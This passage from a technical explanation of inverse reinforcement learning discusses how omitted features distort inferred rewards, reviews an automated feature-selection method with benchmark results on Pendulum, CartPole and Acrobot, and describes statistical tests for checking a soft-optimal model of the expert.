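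An observer who knows the dynamics but has only μ_E can find the range of possible values for ν_E by using linear programming over the occupancy measures of policies whose μ equals μ_E. In the deterministic two-choice example with μ_E = 1/2, the expert must choose a at least half the time, so the probability of b is between 0 and 1/2. Suppose the omitted feature records ending the episode immediately and has a weight of −10. If the expert never chooses b, the maximum-entropy policy loses 2.5 compared with the expert, and Abbeel and Ng's mixture loses 5. If the expert chooses b half the time, the mixture loses nothing, but the observer cannot distinguish this case from the first without the recordings.

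Leaving out a feature can also distort the weights inferred for the others. Suppose a driver likes fast roads, with weight 2, and dislikes noisy ones, with weight −3. If the fast roads in the recordings are also the noisy ones, an observer who considers only speed gives it a weight of −1. That weight fits the recorded choices perfectly, but the observer would wrongly predict that the driver avoids quiet fast roads.

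*Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) uses expert demonstrations to choose features. The candidates are the state variables, such as a pole's angle and speed, and all their squares and pairwise products. Matching the averages of these candidates matches the means and covariances of the states visited. With d state variables, there are d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates, so the method selects a smaller set.

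1. Estimate how common each recorded state is, by smoothing the distribution of all states in the demonstrations.
2. Add up the logarithms of these estimates along each trajectory, which gives a high score to trajectories that pass through common states.
3. Compute the count of every candidate feature for each trajectory.
4. Rank the features by how strongly their counts are related to the trajectory scores, using an F-statistic, and keep the highest-ranked ones.

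The first step of the procedure requires every recorded state, and the ranking requires one score and one set of feature counts per trajectory. Averaging over all trajectories would remove the variation that the ranking depends on.

The method was tested on three simulated control tasks, with 200 demonstrations each for Pendulum and CartPole and 100 for Acrobot. After the features were chosen, the weights were fitted by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and a policy was trained on the learned reward. The table shows average returns under the true reward over ten test runs; higher is better.

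| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.8 | 8.4 | −500.0 |
| Random selection | −846.9 | 8.4 | −499.8 |
| Chosen by hand | −214.1 | 92.9 | −500.0 |
| All candidates | −220.8 | 114.7 | −132.3 |
| Automatic selection | −216.8 | 454.9 | −134.6 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | −157.0 | 500.0 | −73.5 |

Automatically selected features performed about as well as the best set of learned features on Pendulum and Acrobot, and much better on CartPole. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that using all the candidate features may have failed on CartPole because of noise or chance correlations.

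The ranking step relies on some rough approximations. It treats the states in a trajectory as if they were independent and assumes that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward. It also evaluates each feature separately, so it can miss a feature that matters only in combination with others.

It may be especially poor at finding the serious omissions described above. If an expert always avoids collisions, the collision count is zero in every demonstration, so it can't vary with the trajectory scores. A designer would have to add that feature from outside knowledge. Polynomials of the recorded state also can't represent something the sensors never measured, such as a cyclist outside the camera's view.

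### Checking the model of the expert

A summary that is sufficient for θ can still discard evidence about whether the model is correct. If the model is correct, the probabilities of the omitted details given the summary don't depend on θ. The details therefore don't help estimate θ once the summary is known, but an observer can use them to test the model without knowing θ.

In the deterministic two-choice example, a soft-optimal expert with γ = 1 is equally likely to end the episode immediately (b) or decline the feature (a, L, d), whatever the value of θ. This allows an exact test of the model, because about half of the recordings with a count of 0 should be b. Suppose the expert instead always chooses a, then flips a coin to decide whether to take the feature, and takes it in 10 of 20 recordings. The other ten are all (a, L, d). Under the soft-optimal model, a split this uneven among those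 ten, in either direction, has probability 1/512, about 0.002, but the average count alone does not show the split.

The feature-matching loss doesn't reveal the problem either. With exact expectations, its value at the best-fitting weights is

β × (the expert's causal entropy + the remaining Kullback–Leibler divergence).

For this expert, with β = 1, the total is 1.04, of which 0.69 is the expert's entropy and 0.35 is the divergence. A soft-optimal expert with the same μ would have the same total but no divergence. The observer needs the recorded choices to estimate the expert's entropy and separate it from the divergence.

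In a random environment, the observer can compare how often the expert took each action with how often the fitted model predicts it. Suppose the expert chooses a in all 24 recordings of the random two-choice example, reaches L in 12 of them and takes the feature in 6. The average feature count is 0.25. With β = 1, both feature matching and maximum likelihood give exactly θ = ln 3, but the fitted model predicts the expert's choices poorly.

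| Choice | Recorded | Expected at θ = ln 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a at the start | 24 | 16 |
| b at the start | 0 | 8 |
| c in L | 6 | 9 |
| d in L | 6 | 3 |

Pearson's chi-squared statistic adds up (recorded − expected)²/expected over the four rows, which gives 4 + 8 + 1 + 3 = 16. Two free action frequencies minus one fitted weight leaves one degree of freedom. If the model were right, a value at least this large would have a probability of about 0.00006. That figure is approximate because some expected counts are small, but the mismatch is clear. Changing β wouldn't fix it, because the choice probabilities in this example depend only on θ/β.

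Another test is whether the covariance of Σₜ A_φ(sₜ, aₜ) across demonstrations is close to βH, as it should be if the model is right. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this equality to analyse the efficiency of maximum likelihood. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, the covariance of the feature counts of individual trajectories is enough for the test. When transitions are random, the observer needs the states and actions of each trajectory to remove the variation those transitions cause.

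With ten deliveries per demonstration, the number of north deliveries should have a variance of 2.5 for the single indifferent courier and 25 for an equal mix of specialists. The usual standard errors from the single-courier model would therefore be too small by a factor of about three. An observer can correct them by replacing βH + N in the formula for Cov[θ̂] with the covariance of the actual counts, but the fitted weights would still describe neither specialist.

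This test can miss errors that the others detect. In the deterministic two-choice example, the count is always 0 or 1, so matching its average also matches its variance. The expert who always chooses a and then flips a coin would pass.

State-action counts preserve action frequencies but not the order of the demonstrations. Suppose a driver takes the tunnel on every second trip. After 20 trips, the counts show ten through the tunnel and ten on the open road. A soft-optimal model with no preference between the routes fits these counts perfectly. If the trips were independent, all 184,756 possible orders of ten tunnel trips and ten road trips would be equally likely. Only two of these alternate perfectly, so the probability of perfect alternation would be about 1 in 92,000.
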